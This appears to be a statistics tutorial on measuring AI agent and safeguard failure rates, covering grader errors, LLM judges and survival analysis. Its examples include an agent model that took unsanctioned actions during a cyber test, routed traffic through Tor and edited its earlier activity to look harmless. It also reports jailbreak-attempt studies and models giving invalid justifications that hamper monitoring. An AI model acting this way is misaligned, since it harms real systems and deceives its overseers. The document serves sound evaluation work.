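| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with at least one | Share of runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
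| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 19 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The 8.2% figure depends on how many runs AISI happened to give each model, and no model in the table has that failure rate. Leaving out Mythos 5 would reduce it to 1 in 79, or 1.3%. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to this behavior, the ten runs that showed it would split at least as unevenly as nine and one only about 2% of the time by chance (Fisher's exact test). The links between runs weaken that result somewhat, but pooling the two models is still hard to justify.

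Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. These percentages have the same weakness as the single trained model, because all the replays start from one situation. More replays would give a more precise estimate of what Mythos 5 does at that point, but would not show how often it gets there.

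The clean records of the other five models also don't show that those models are immune. They had only 44 runs between them, and pooling those runs is as questionable as pooling the runs of the two models that failed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but other models from several developers gave similar results.

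### Failures that nobody notices

AISI found the incident partly by luck. The behavior began on July 25, and on July 28 the institute's general security monitoring detected traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring on the evaluation itself. If the agent had not used Tor, the published count for those 122 runs might well have been zero. After the detection, AISI searched all the runs with automated scans and expert reading, so the ten are the ones this search found.

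A *grader* is whoever or whatever decides whether a trial failed: a person, a program or another AI model. Its *sensitivity* s is the share of real failures that it catches. If each trial fails with probability p, the grader records a failure with probability ps, so ps takes the place of p in the zero-failure formula, which becomes

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n))/s, or about 3/(ns).

To account for failures the grader misses, divide the original upper bound by the grader's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches. With 300 clean runs, the bound rises from 1% to 1.25% if the grader catches 80% of failures, and to 2% if it catches half. If all ten of the agent's runs had been clean, a grader that catches half of failures would have raised the bound from 25.9% to 52%. To show a failure rate below 1% with a grader that catches 80% of failures, a team needs 373 clean runs instead of 299.

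The team can estimate s by giving the grader some trials that are known failures. If the grader catches eight out of ten, the Wilson interval for s runs from 49% to 94%, so the bound from 300 clean runs could be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.0%. Known failures may also be easier to spot than the ones that matter, which would make the grader seem more sensitive than it is. In AISI's most serious case, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models often gave invalid justifications for their actions, and warn that this could make monitoring harder.

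Some failures never reach the grader. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and that these contained a fourth incident. Testing the grader on the transcripts it did read would not have revealed this truncation.

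Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding four out of four is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 47% (0.05^(1/4) = 0.47). At that sensitivity, a search would miss all four of four further incidents only about 8% of the time, but it would miss a single one 53% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against a large number of hidden incidents but weak evidence against one or two, provided that hidden incidents are no harder to find than the known ones. AISI is also auditing its old evaluations, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that around 40,000 transcripts have been scanned so far.

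### Correcting for false alarms

Graders also flag trials in which nothing went wrong. The *specificity* is the share of clean trials that the grader correctly leaves alone. If the true failure rate is p, the share of trials that it flags is

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

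p = (q + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 10% of runs. The corrected failure rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%. In a thousand runs, the grader would correctly flag about 53 of 67 failures and wrongly flag about 47 of 933 clean runs, so nearly half of its flags would be false alarms.

If the same grader had flagged two of the agent's ten runs, the corrected rate would still be 20%, because at that rate the misses and false alarms cancel, but the interval would be wider. Correcting the Clopper–Pearson limits of 2.5% and 55.6% gives a negative lower limit, which is set to 0%, and an upper limit of 67%.

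When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends heavily on the specificity. In the example with 10% of trials flagged, reducing the sensitivity from 80% to 60% raises the corrected rate from 6.7% to 9.1%. Reducing the specificity from 95% to 90% lowers the corrected rate to zero, because false alarms would then account for every flag. If the specificity is below 90%, the formula gives a negative failure rate.

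So the grader's own error rates need intervals, especially if they come from a small test. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/a + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/b] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where Se is the sensitivity, estimated from a known failures, and Sp is the specificity, estimated from b known clean runs. Suppose the grader flags 10% of 500 runs, and the team has checked it on 20 known failures and 40 known clean runs. Treating the grader's error rates as exact gives 6.7% plus or minus 3.5 points. Including their uncertainty gives plus or minus 9.2 points, which takes the lower end below zero. (This is a Wald-type interval, so it's only good for showing where the uncertainty comes from.) More than 80% of the variance is due to the 40 clean runs, so the team would gain far more from checking the grader on another hundred clean runs than from adding hundreds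 of runs to the evaluation.

### Language models as graders

Evaluators increasingly use a language model as the grader, or "judge", because people can't read thousands of long transcripts. They usually have people score a small sample, show that the judge mostly agrees with those people, and then analyze the judge's scores as if people had produced them. Arawjo (2026) tested this practice in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and built a free software package, evalstats, to replace it.

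Some of the simulations, which did not involve a judge, compared interval methods on evaluations with 15 to 100 items, using synthetic data and samples from real benchmarks. The Wilson interval performed best for pass/fail results, in agreement with Bowyer and colleagues. Bootstrap intervals were almost always too narrow. No bootstrap method reached its stated coverage for the difference between two systems that answered the same pass/fail questions, even with 100 items. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the agent's ten runs.

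The simulations measured how often a test using a judge's scores finds a difference between two groups that are really the same, which should happen 5% of the time. For pass/fail scores, the false positive rate was about 37% even when the judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers call 0.81 "almost perfect". For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest at agreement of about 0.8 to 0.9. High agreement can raise the risk because a judge that agrees closely with people can still slightly favor one group, and a test detects a small, steady bias more easily when there is less noise.

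Arawjo also gives an example with real data, in which six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics. The average of their scores agreed with human raters' scores at a weighted kappa of 0.66. When analyzed directly, the models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47).

The package corrects such errors with *prediction-powered inference*, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. People label a random sample of the trials, and the analyst uses the sample to estimate the judge's average error. For a failure rate, the simplest version is

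share of all trials the judge flags + average of (human label − judge label) in the sample,

with 1 for a failure and 0 for a clean trial. Say a judge flags 10% of 500 runs. People label 50 of the runs at random and find that the judge flagged five of them, three wrongly, and missed nothing. The average error is 3/50, or 6 points, so the corrected rate is 4%.

The 6-point correction comes from only 50 runs, and including its uncertainty makes the margin on the 4% estimate about 7 points. Subtracting the 6 points and treating the 500 adjusted scores as human ones would give a margin of only 1.7 points. On the essays, the corrected analysis found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of which essays people labeled, it gave a significant overall result 5% of the time. Arawjo's corrected tests also stayed close to the intended 5% in simulations that combined several kinds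 of judge bias.

An automated judge saves only a modest amount of human labor unless it is good. If people label L of N trials and the judge's scores have correlation r with the human labels, combining the two gives an estimate about as precise as L/(1 − r²(1 − L/N)) human labels would give alone. With 30 labels, 300 trials and r² = 0.4, that is about 47 labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, with an absolute minimum of 15, and considers a judge with r² below 0.2 not worth using. The labeled trials must be chosen at random and must not be used to tune the judge.

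Thirty random labels are too few to evaluate the judge when the safeguard rarely fails. If 2% of runs fail, there is a 55% chance that a random sample of 30 contains no failures (0.98^30 = 0.55). The team can then estimate how often the judge raises false alarms, but not how often it misses failures. If the judge also matches all 30 human labels, the correction treats it as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labeled set in that case, one false alarm and one miss. This keeps the interval from being far too narrow, but to measure the judge's sensitivity, the team still has to give it a reasonable number of real or planted failures and count how many it catches.

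## Estimating failure over time from censored trials

Without assumptions about the four interrupted runs, an evaluator can only say that the agent's probability of failing within 40 hours is between 2.5% and 87.8%. Survival analysis narrows this range by assuming *independent censoring*, which means that runs stopped at any given hour would have faced the same risk from then on as the runs that continued. Censoring that violates this assumption is called informative.

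### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published their estimator in 1958. It looks only at the moments when something fails. At each one, the evaluator counts the runs *at risk*, meaning those still going just before it, and works out the share that got through. Multiplying these shares gives the survival function:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all failure times up to t,

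where d is the number of failures at that time and n is the number of runs at risk.

| Hour | What happened | Runs at risk just before | Share that got through | S(t) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One run stopped early | 10 | | 1 |
| 6 | One failure | 9 | 8/9 | 0.889 |
| 10 | Two runs stopped early | 8 | | 0.889 |
| 18 | One run stopped early | 6 | | 0.889 |
| 25 | One failure | 5 | 4/5 | 0.711 |
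| 40 | Four runs reached the limit | 4 | | 0.711 |

S(40) is 8/9 × 4/5 = 0.711, so the estimated chance of a failure within 40 hours is 28.9%. This lies between the two naive estimates, 20% if we count the interrupted runs as safe and 33% if we exclude them. We multiply the fractions because a run that reaches 40 hours must get past hour 6 and, having done so, get past hour 25. The chance of the first is estimated from nine runs and the chance of the second from five.

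Passing weight between runs gives the same answer and shows more clearly what happens to the interrupted ones. Each run starts with a tenth of the total weight, and whenever a run stops early, its weight is split equally among the runs still going. The tenth from the run that stopped at hour 3 goes to the other nine, so each weighs 1/9, or 11.1%. By hour 25, the five remaining runs have also received the weight of the three that stopped at hours 10 and 18, so each weighs 17.8%. The failures at hours 6 and 25 remove 11.1% and 17.8%, a total of 28.9%.

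Later failures therefore affect the estimate more, and so do mistakes about them. If the failure at hour 25 turned out to be a grader's false alarm, and the run had simply ended then, the estimate would drop from 28.9% to 11.1%. The same mistake at hour 6 would lower it only to 20%.

The estimate at 40 hours depends on the order of the failures and stops, but not on their exact times. If the second failure had come at hour 39 instead of hour 25, five runs would still have been at risk, and S(40) would still be 0.711. With two failures, the curve can only have two steps, so the flat stretch between hours 6 and 25 doesn't mean that those hours are safe. The curve ends at hour 40 because no runs remain at risk after that.

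### Assuming a constant hazard

A team that is willing to assume more can suppose that the hazard is the same at every hour. Call it λ. A run that fails at hour t contributes λ × exp(−λt) to the probability of the data, and a run that stops at hour t without a failure contributes exp(−λt). Multiplying the ten contributions gives λ² × exp(−232λ), which is largest when

λ = failures / exposure = 2/232 = 0.0086 per hour.

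Over 40 hours the cumulative hazard is 0.345, so the failure probability is 1 − exp(−0.345), or 29.2%. That is almost exactly the Kaplan–Meier figure, but the agreement is mostly luck, as other times show:

| Hours | Failure probability, Kaplan–Meier | Failure probability, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| 20 | 11.1% | 15.8% |
| 30 | 28.9% | 22.8% |
| 40 | 28.9% | 29.2% |

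For 20-hour runs, the estimates from the two shapes differ by almost five percentage points. Two failures are far too few to show which shape is closer to the truth.

For an interval, the evaluator treats the number of failures as following a *Poisson distribution*, which describes counts of events that occur independently at a steady rate. Scholz (2007) derives the limits by the same argument as the Clopper–Pearson limits for a proportion. For two observed failures, the limits on the expected count are 0.242 and 7.22. Textbooks usually write the limits on the rate with percentiles of the chi-square distribution, which give the same numbers:

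lower limit = χ²(2.5%, 2k degrees of freedom) / (2 × exposure) = 0.484/464 = 0.0010 per hour,

upper limit = χ²(97.5%, 2k + 2 degrees of freedom) / (2 × exposure) = 14.45/464 = 0.0311 per hour,

where k is the number of failures. Converted to 40-hour failure probabilities, the interval runs from 4.1% to 71.2%. (It is approximate, because the exposure is not fixed in advance: each failure ends a run and cuts the total short.)

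Assuming a constant hazard makes every hour interchangeable. Ten runs of 23.2 hours, or 232 runs of one hour, would give the same estimate and interval as the agent's 232 hours if they also contained two failures. This helps a team with many short runs, but the estimate depends heavily on the hazard being constant, because an agent that only fails after a day of running would never fail in a one-hour run.

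### Greenwood's interval and the log-log repair

Most software puts an interval around the Kaplan–Meier estimate with *Greenwood's formula*. The logarithm of S(t) is a sum with one term for each failure time, and each term has a variance of roughly d/(n(n − d)). Adding these up and converting back from logarithms gives

variance of S(t) ≈ S(t)² × sum of d/(n(n − d)).

For the ten runs, the sum is 1/(9 × 8) + 1/(5 × 4) = 0.0639. Multiplying by 0.711² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.180. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate runs from 0.36 to 1.06 for S(40), but the upper limit is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

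When no run stops early, Greenwood's formula reduces to p̂(1 − p̂)/n, the variance in the Wald interval, so Greenwood's interval shares the Wald interval's faults. For example, both have zero width when there are no failures. Wang (2006), in *Small-sample studies on right censored data with discrete failure times*, proves that the formula strictly underestimates the variance of the Kaplan–Meier estimate, as statisticians had long suspected.

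Documentation for the statistics program SAS describes the usual remedy for impossible values. The analyst builds the interval on a transformed scale that has no end points and then converts it back. The log-log transformation, ln(−ln S), is a common choice. The limits become S^c and S^(1/c), where

c = exp(1.96 × √(sum of d/(n(n − d))) / |ln S|).

For the ten runs, c is exp(1.96 × 0.253/0.341) = 4.28. The limits for S are 0.711^4.28 = 0.23 and 0.711^(1/4.28) = 0.92, so the interval for the failure probability is 8% to 77%. This interval always stays between 0 and 1, but it still uses Greenwood's sum. It can't be calculated when there are no failures, because ln S is then 0 and the formula for c divides by it.

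Another repair asks how many complete runs would carry the same information. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* faces the agent's problem in a clinic, where some patients drop out before doctors can see whether the malaria returns. It recommends an effective sample size that it credits to Peto:

effective sample size = (n − d)/S(t).

At hour 25 this is 4/0.711, or 5.6 runs. With 5.6 runs and a failure probability of 28.9%, the Wilson formula gives an interval of 7% to 68%. This takes a minute with a calculator and seems a reasonable rough method when no special software is available.

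A less visible defect of Greenwood's sum is that it changes only when something fails. Suppose three of the agent's last four runs had stopped at hour 26 and only one had reached hour 40. Greenwood's interval and the log-log interval for S(40) would both stay the same, even though the estimate for hours 26 to 40 would be based on one run instead of four.

### The beta product procedure

*Pointwise confidence intervals for a survival distribution with small samples* (Fay, Brittain and Proschan, 2013) presents the *beta product confidence procedure*, designed for when failures are few, censoring is heavy, and estimates are needed late in the survival curve. The procedure assumes only that censoring is independent, so the hazard can have any shape.

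Fay and Brittain explain the construction in *Beta Product Confidence Procedure Confidence Intervals and Discrete Data*. At the moment when a randomly chosen trial fails, the true survival function S(t) is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, because a tenth of all trials fail while S falls from 1 to 0.9, another tenth while it falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and so on. When the first of n trials fails, S has therefore fallen to the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, which follows a Beta(n, 1) distribution. Each later failure multiplies S by another random factor of this kind, with n equal to the number of trials then at risk.

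For the ten runs, the value of S at the second failure is distributed as Beta(9, 1) × Beta(5, 1). The upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of this product, 0.964. For the lower limit, the procedure has to allow for whatever S loses after hour 25 without producing a visible failure. It takes the worst case, in which the next failure is just about to happen, and multiplies by one more factor, Beta(4, 1), because four runs are still at risk. The 2.5th percentile of the triple product is 0.246. The 40-hour failure probability is therefore between 3.6% and 75.4%. (Strictly, these limits apply up to the instant before the 40-hour limit, when the last four runs leave the risk set.)

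The extra factor fixes the defect in Greenwood's sum. With only one run left after hour 26, the factor becomes Beta(1, 1). The lower limit for S just before hour 40 then falls to 0.018, so the upper limit on the failure probability rises from 75% to 98%. The interval is this wide because one surviving run is almost no evidence about hours 26 to 40.

If no run stops early, the product of the factors is a single beta distribution. With ten complete runs and two failures, Beta(10, 1) × Beta(9, 1) is Beta(9, 2), and multiplying by the extra factor gives Beta(8, 3). The corresponding distributions for the failure probability are Beta(2, 9) and Beta(3, 8), which give the Clopper–Pearson limits of 2.5% and 55.6%. The procedure therefore extends the exact interval for a proportion to censored data.

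It is also conservative, like the exact interval. *bpcp package for pointwise confidence intervals for a survival distribution*, an announcement of free software for the method, states that coverage is guaranteed when there is no censoring and under progressive Type II censoring, a laboratory design that removes set numbers of surviving items at each failure. Coverage is not guaranteed under ordinary independent censoring, but it was at least 95% in simulations of nominal 95% intervals. The announcement also states that when there are few failures, older methods can far too often put the lower limit for S above its true value at the late end of the curve, which gives false reassurance about a safeguard.

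Anyone who finds the interval too wide can use a mid-P version. According to the software manual, Fay's *Beta Product Confidence Procedure for Right Censored Data*, this version has coverage closer to 95% on average but is not designed to keep coverage from ever falling below 95%.

| Method | Estimated 40-hour failure probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, Poisson limits | 29.2% | 4% to 71% |
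| Kaplan–Meier, Greenwood | 28.9% | −6% to 64% |
| Kaplan–Meier, log-log | 28.9% | 8% to 77% |
| Kaplan–Meier, effective sample size and Wilson | 28.9% | 7% to 68% |
| Kaplan–Meier, beta product | 28.9% | 4% to 75% |
| Kaplan–Meier, beta product with mid-P | 28.9% | 5% to 71% |

The interruptions affect the upper limit more here than the choice of method does. If all ten runs had finished with two failures, the exact upper limit would have been 56%. Losing parts of four runs raised it to 75%, and assuming a constant hazard lowers it by only about four percentage points.

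All these intervals are *pointwise*, meaning each applies to a single time, which the evaluator should choose in advance. The limits drawn around a whole survival curve are usually pointwise too, so they are less likely to contain the entire true curve than readers tend to assume. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* reports 1,000 simulated studies of 200 subjects each, in which the pointwise 95% limits contained the entire true curve only 38.8% of the time. An evaluator who looks over the curve and quotes the interval at its most striking point needs a simultaneous band, which is wider.

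### Six short runs and no failures

Safety trials often record no failures, and censoring is most harmful in these cases because it is so easy to overlook. Suppose an evaluator wants a one-sided 95% upper bound on the probability that an agent fails within 40 hours. The agent never fails in ten runs, but six of the runs stop at hour 10 and only four reach hour 40. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of S(40) is then 1, Greenwood's interval has zero width, and the log-log interval is undefined.

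Ignoring the censoring and treating this as ten clean runs gives 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%.

If the hazard is constant, the evaluator uses the total exposure, which is 6 × 10 + 4 × 40 = 220 hours. The probability of seeing no failures in 220 hours is exp(−220λ). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of λ = 2.996/220, or about one failure per 73 hours. This is the rule of three again, with hours in place of trials. The upper bound on the probability of failure over 40 hours is 1 − exp(−0.545), or 42%.

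The four complete runs alone give an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%. The beta product procedure gives the same 53%, since with no failures and four runs at risk, the lower limit for S is the 5th percentile of Beta(4, 1). The six short runs add 60 hours without a failure but don't lower the upper limit. A method that assumes nothing about the hazard has to allow for an agent that never fails in its first ten hours but often fails later, and the short runs are no evidence against such an agent.

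The three bounds turn out to be one calculation with different assumptions about when the danger comes. Suppose the hazard has one constant value up to hour 10 and another constant value afterwards:

| Hazard after hour 10, compared with before | 95% upper bound on 40-hour failure |
|---|---|
| Zero (all the risk comes early) | 26% |
| Half as high | 37% |
| The same | 42% |
| Twice as high | 46% |
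| All the risk comes late | 53% |

So an evaluator who ignores the censoring in effect assumes that nothing can go wrong after hour 10. The 26% is a valid bound on the probability of failure within the first 10 hours, which all ten runs completed, but not on the probability of failure within 40 hours.

Without evidence about the hazard, 53% is the figure to report. If the team has good reason to believe the risk is steady, 42% is defensible, provided it states that assumption beside the number.

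Assuming a constant hazard lets a team divide its testing among more and shorter runs, but it doesn't reduce the total hours needed to support a strong claim. To show that the 40-hour failure probability is below 5%, a team would need about 2,340 hours without a failure under this assumption, or 58.4 full runs. The formula for complete trials gives 59.

### Survival curves for language models

Researchers have started to draw survival curves for language models, measuring time in attempts, turns or steps instead of hours. In the three studies discussed here, each trial runs until it fails or reaches a limit shared by all trials. Because no trial is censored before that limit, the Kaplan–Meier estimate at the limit is one minus the share of trials that failed, and the intervals for complete trials apply. The curves also show when failures happened, which a single success rate does not.

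Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, gave three small models 60 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with up to ten attempts at each request. Twenty requests concerned misinformation, 20 illegal activities and 20 general harm. A failure was a response that gave specific, usable help. The models have three to four billion parameters, and Topol ran them on a laptop.

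| Model | Requests that led to a failure | 95% Wilson interval | S(5) | S(10) | Reported median | Kaplan–Meier median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 of 60 | 5% to 20% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2 | Not reached |
| Phi-3 Mini | 31 of 60 | 39% to 64% | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2 | Between 6 and 10 |
| Qwen 3 | 4 of 60 | 3% to 16% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6 | Not reached |

Phi-3 Mini was clearly the weakest of the three. The other two were too close to rank, and Topol's test found no significant difference between their curves (p = 0.48).

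The reported medians are wrong, or at least misnamed. The median of a survival curve is the time at which S(t) falls to one half. For Llama, S is still 0.90 after ten attempts, so the median is unknown. The reported 2 is probably the median among the six requests that did lead to a failure. Someone who saw only that number would think that half of all requests get through by the second attempt, when nine in ten had still not got through after ten.

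*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports a median with the same problem, from a much bigger experiment of 84,540 episodes on eight models. At each of 20 steps, an agent could either claim a small reward, which ended the episode and counted as failure, or wait for a larger reward at the end. The reported overall median is 17 steps, but 82.4% of the episodes lasted to the end without a claim, so a Kaplan–Meier median cannot exist.

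The 17 cannot be the median among the episodes that failed, although they describe it that way in one passage. They report a *restricted mean survival time* of 16.47 steps. This is the area under the survival curve up to the limit, or the average number of steps before a failure or the end. The steps run from 0 to 19, so the 82.4% of episodes that lasted to the end contribute 0.824 × 19, or 15.7 steps, to this average. The 17.6% that failed contribute the remaining 0.8 steps, or about 4.6 steps each. If half of the failures had come at step 17 or later, their average would have to be at least 8.5. Failures in this experiment mostly came early, and 6.2% of all episodes ended at the first decision.

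The restricted mean is a better summary than the median when most trials never fail, because it always exists. It is meaningful only when reported with its time limit, since an average of 16.47 steps out of 20 does not predict what would happen over 200 steps.

### Why the hazard seems to fall

In both studies, failures cluster near the start. Phi-3 Mini failed on 26 of the 60 requests within five attempts, but on only 5 of the remaining 34 in the next five. A constant hazard fitted to the first five attempts would predict failures on about 68% of requests by the tenth, but the actual figure was 52%. In the 20-step experiment, a constant hazard would give a failure rate of about 1% per step, but the rate at the first step was six times that.

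Topol interprets the early peak for Phi-3 Mini as "a critical window where safety guardrails weaken" and suggests closer monitoring or resetting the conversation during it. But the protocol starts each request in a fresh conversation and studies single-turn attempts. If every attempt also began afresh, the model had no memory of earlier attempts that could have weakened its guardrails. A simpler explanation is that some requests are easier than others. Suppose that half of 100 requests have a 50% chance of succeeding on every attempt, and the other half never succeed. On average, 25 of the 100 get through on the first attempt, 12.5 of the remaining 75 on the second, and 6.25 of the remaining 62.5 on the third. The hazard for the whole group falls from 25% to 17% to 10% because the easier requests succeed and leave the group, even though the chance for each request never changes.

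A falling hazard in pooled data is therefore weak evidence that surviving for a while makes a system safer, because the pool may simply mix trials with different hazards. If the model itself changes over time, the team should guard the dangerous period. If the requests differ, it should find out which ones easily defeat the safeguard and fix how the safeguard handles them.

The 20-step experiment mixed episodes with very different failure rates. Bogdanov and colleagues combined eight models with 64 sets of conditions, such as telling the agent that it was a child. Compared with an adult persona, the child persona multiplied the odds of a claim at each step by 8.65, and a senior persona by 5.6. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accounted for 4,545 of the 13,780 failures that they classified, and GPT-4o-mini for 15. If each model ran about equally often, roughly 43% of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's episodes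 failed and 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's, so the pooled survival curve describes neither model.

The number of episodes also makes the result look more precise than it is. If all 84,540 were independent, the margin of error on the failure share would be about a quarter of a percentage point. But in half of the conditions, the agents could see what other agents had done, so those episodes were not independent. The reported 14,025 early claims are also 16.6% of the total, not the stated 17.6%, a gap four times as wide as the margin. Averaging over conditions instead of episodes might explain the gap. Claiming a marshmallow early causes no harm, and Bogdanov and colleagues say that the task is a controlled stress test and no substitute for testing real deployments.

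### A judge gets ten chances to be wrong

Grading errors have different effects when a trial continues until its first failure. Topol used a language model as the judge. On a separate set of 749 human-labeled responses, the judge agreed with the labels on 76.5%, disagreed on 17.1% and gave an in-between rating to the rest. Topol notes that this level of disagreement is similar to that in other work in the field.

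Each attempt gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm, and the first alarm ends the trial. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of safe responses, and its errors were independent, it would record a failure for 9.6% of requests over ten attempts even if every response was safe (1 − 0.99^10). Qwen's failure share was 6.7%, so a false-alarm rate of 0.7% per attempt would be enough to produce all four of its failures. Four failures are too few for the judge to have wrongly flagged anything close to 17% of Qwen's responses, but all four could be real or all could be false alarms.

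Missed failures distort the curve less than false alarms do. When the judge misses a failure, the trial continues, and the model may fail again on the next attempt. If the judge catches that failure, the trial is recorded as failing later than it did. A judge that misses half of all failures would make the curve too high at the first attempt, but for a request that succeeds most of the time, the curve would be nearly correct by the tenth. Errors from false alarms instead build up towards the end of the curve. People with limited time to check the judge's work should look first at the recorded failures of the models that seem safest, which for Qwen means reading four responses.

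### Letting the hazard depend on the trial

Mixtures are less of a problem if the analysis accounts for differences between trials. The standard tool is a regression model for the hazard. In the *Cox proportional hazards model*, each trial's hazard is a shared baseline curve multiplied by a factor that depends on the trial's features. The factor stays the same over time, so a feature that doubles the hazard at the first turn also doubles it at the eighth. An *accelerated failure time* model stretches or compresses time instead, so one kind of trial might go through the same curve twice as fast as another.

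Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, compared both kinds on conversations with nine language models. Each conversation began with a question that the model answered correctly, followed by up to eight messages that put pressure on the answer. The first wrong answer counted as the failure. The questions came from a benchmark of 700 in 39 academic subjects. The data contain 36,951 turns but at most 6,300 trials, because each conversation is one trial and each of the nine models was asked at most 700 questions. The study dropped conversations that began with a wrong answer, so its result covers only how well models hold on to correct answers.

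The two kinds of model were about equally good at ranking conversations by how soon they would fail. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the Cox models scored 0.86 to 0.87 and the accelerated failure time models 0.87. They differed more in the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The accelerated failure time models averaged about 0.18, against 0.34 for the Cox models. Li and colleagues attribute the Cox models' worse score to effects that change from turn to turn, which the Cox model does not allow, and their tests find such changes.

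That explanation is probably incomplete. Predicting 50% for every conversation at every turn uses no information and would score 0.25. The Cox models scored worse than that, even though they ranked the conversations well. One of the accelerated failure time models scored 0.000 at the last turn, which would mean perfect prediction. Both results suggest a fault in how the analysis scored censored conversations or turned the models into probabilities, so they are poor grounds for preferring one kind of model over the other.

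In the most surprising finding, an abrupt change in meaning from one message to the next went with a much higher hazard (about 4.7 times as high for GPT-4o), while a larger total change so far went with a lower one. Li and colleagues conclude that models adapt as a conversation shifts. But the total can only grow as a conversation continues, so conversations that survive longer will tend to have larger totals. Analyses that summarize each conversation as a whole, as the accelerated failure time models do, can make this consequence of surviving look like a cause of it. Li and colleagues also report that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change failed sooner, at a median of 4.2 turns compared with nearly 8 for the low-risk group, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

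A fitted hazard model can also warn of a coming failure. At each turn, the probability of a failure within the next two turns is 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t), and the monitor raises an alert when this probability passes a threshold. Li and colleagues tested the monitor on 140 conversations. It raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the 88 that failed, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alert in 19% of the 52 that did not. The Wilson intervals are wide because the sample is small, at 66% to 84% and 11% to 32%. The monitor was run only on finished conversations, so nobody has yet tried acting on its alerts.

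Those percentages come from a test in which 63% of conversations failed. If only 5% of real conversations would fail and the two alert rates stayed the same, about five out of six conversations with an alert would be false alarms.

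## When censoring is related to failure

The survival estimates for the ten runs all assume independent censoring, meaning that a run cut off at hour 10 had the same future risk as one still going then. If the interrupted runs were more dangerous than those that continued, the Kaplan–Meier method shifts their weight to safer runs, and its failure estimate of 28.9% is too low.

A larger evaluation would have the same problem. Suppose half of an agent's runs are safe and never fail, and the other half are risky, with a failure hazard of 0.04 per hour. An operator who can recognize risky runs stops them at the same rate and leaves the safe ones alone. Without the operator, 40% of runs would fail within 40 hours. As the number of runs grows, the Kaplan–Meier estimate approaches 28%. By hour 20, only one in six of the runs still going is risky, compared with nearly one in three without the operator,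 so the estimate for the later hours comes mostly from safe runs.

### Why the run stopped

A time limit fixed in advance is the safest kind of censoring, since nothing the agent does can change it. A fixed token budget is less safe if the analyst measures time in hours, because a confused agent that keeps retrying the same step may use up its tokens in fewer hours and be censored early. Measuring time in tokens removes the problem, because every run then has the same limit. If the team gives different limits to different kinds of task, the assumption that censoring is unrelated to failure can hold only among runs of the same kind.

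A run might crash because of a power cut, which has nothing to do with the agent. It might also crash because the agent started hundreds of processes and filled the memory, and that sort of behavior tends to precede other failures.

Stopping runs that look suspicious usually makes the estimated failure probability too low. If an operator instead stops uneventful runs to free up computers, the estimate will be too high because this removes the safest runs.

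Cancer trials have both problems, and both can make a new drug look better than it is. Fojo and Labadie (2024), in *Harvesting information from Kaplan-Meier plots*, explain that frail patients are more likely to suffer side effects and withdraw, and also more likely to get worse. Suppose 100 patients start the new drug, five frail ones soon withdraw, and the disease then progresses in ten of the other 95. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share without progression is 85/95, or 89.5%. If the five who left also got worse, the true share is 85%. In the comparison group, however, the fitter patients may leave, disappointed that they did not get the new drug, which makes that group look worse than it should.

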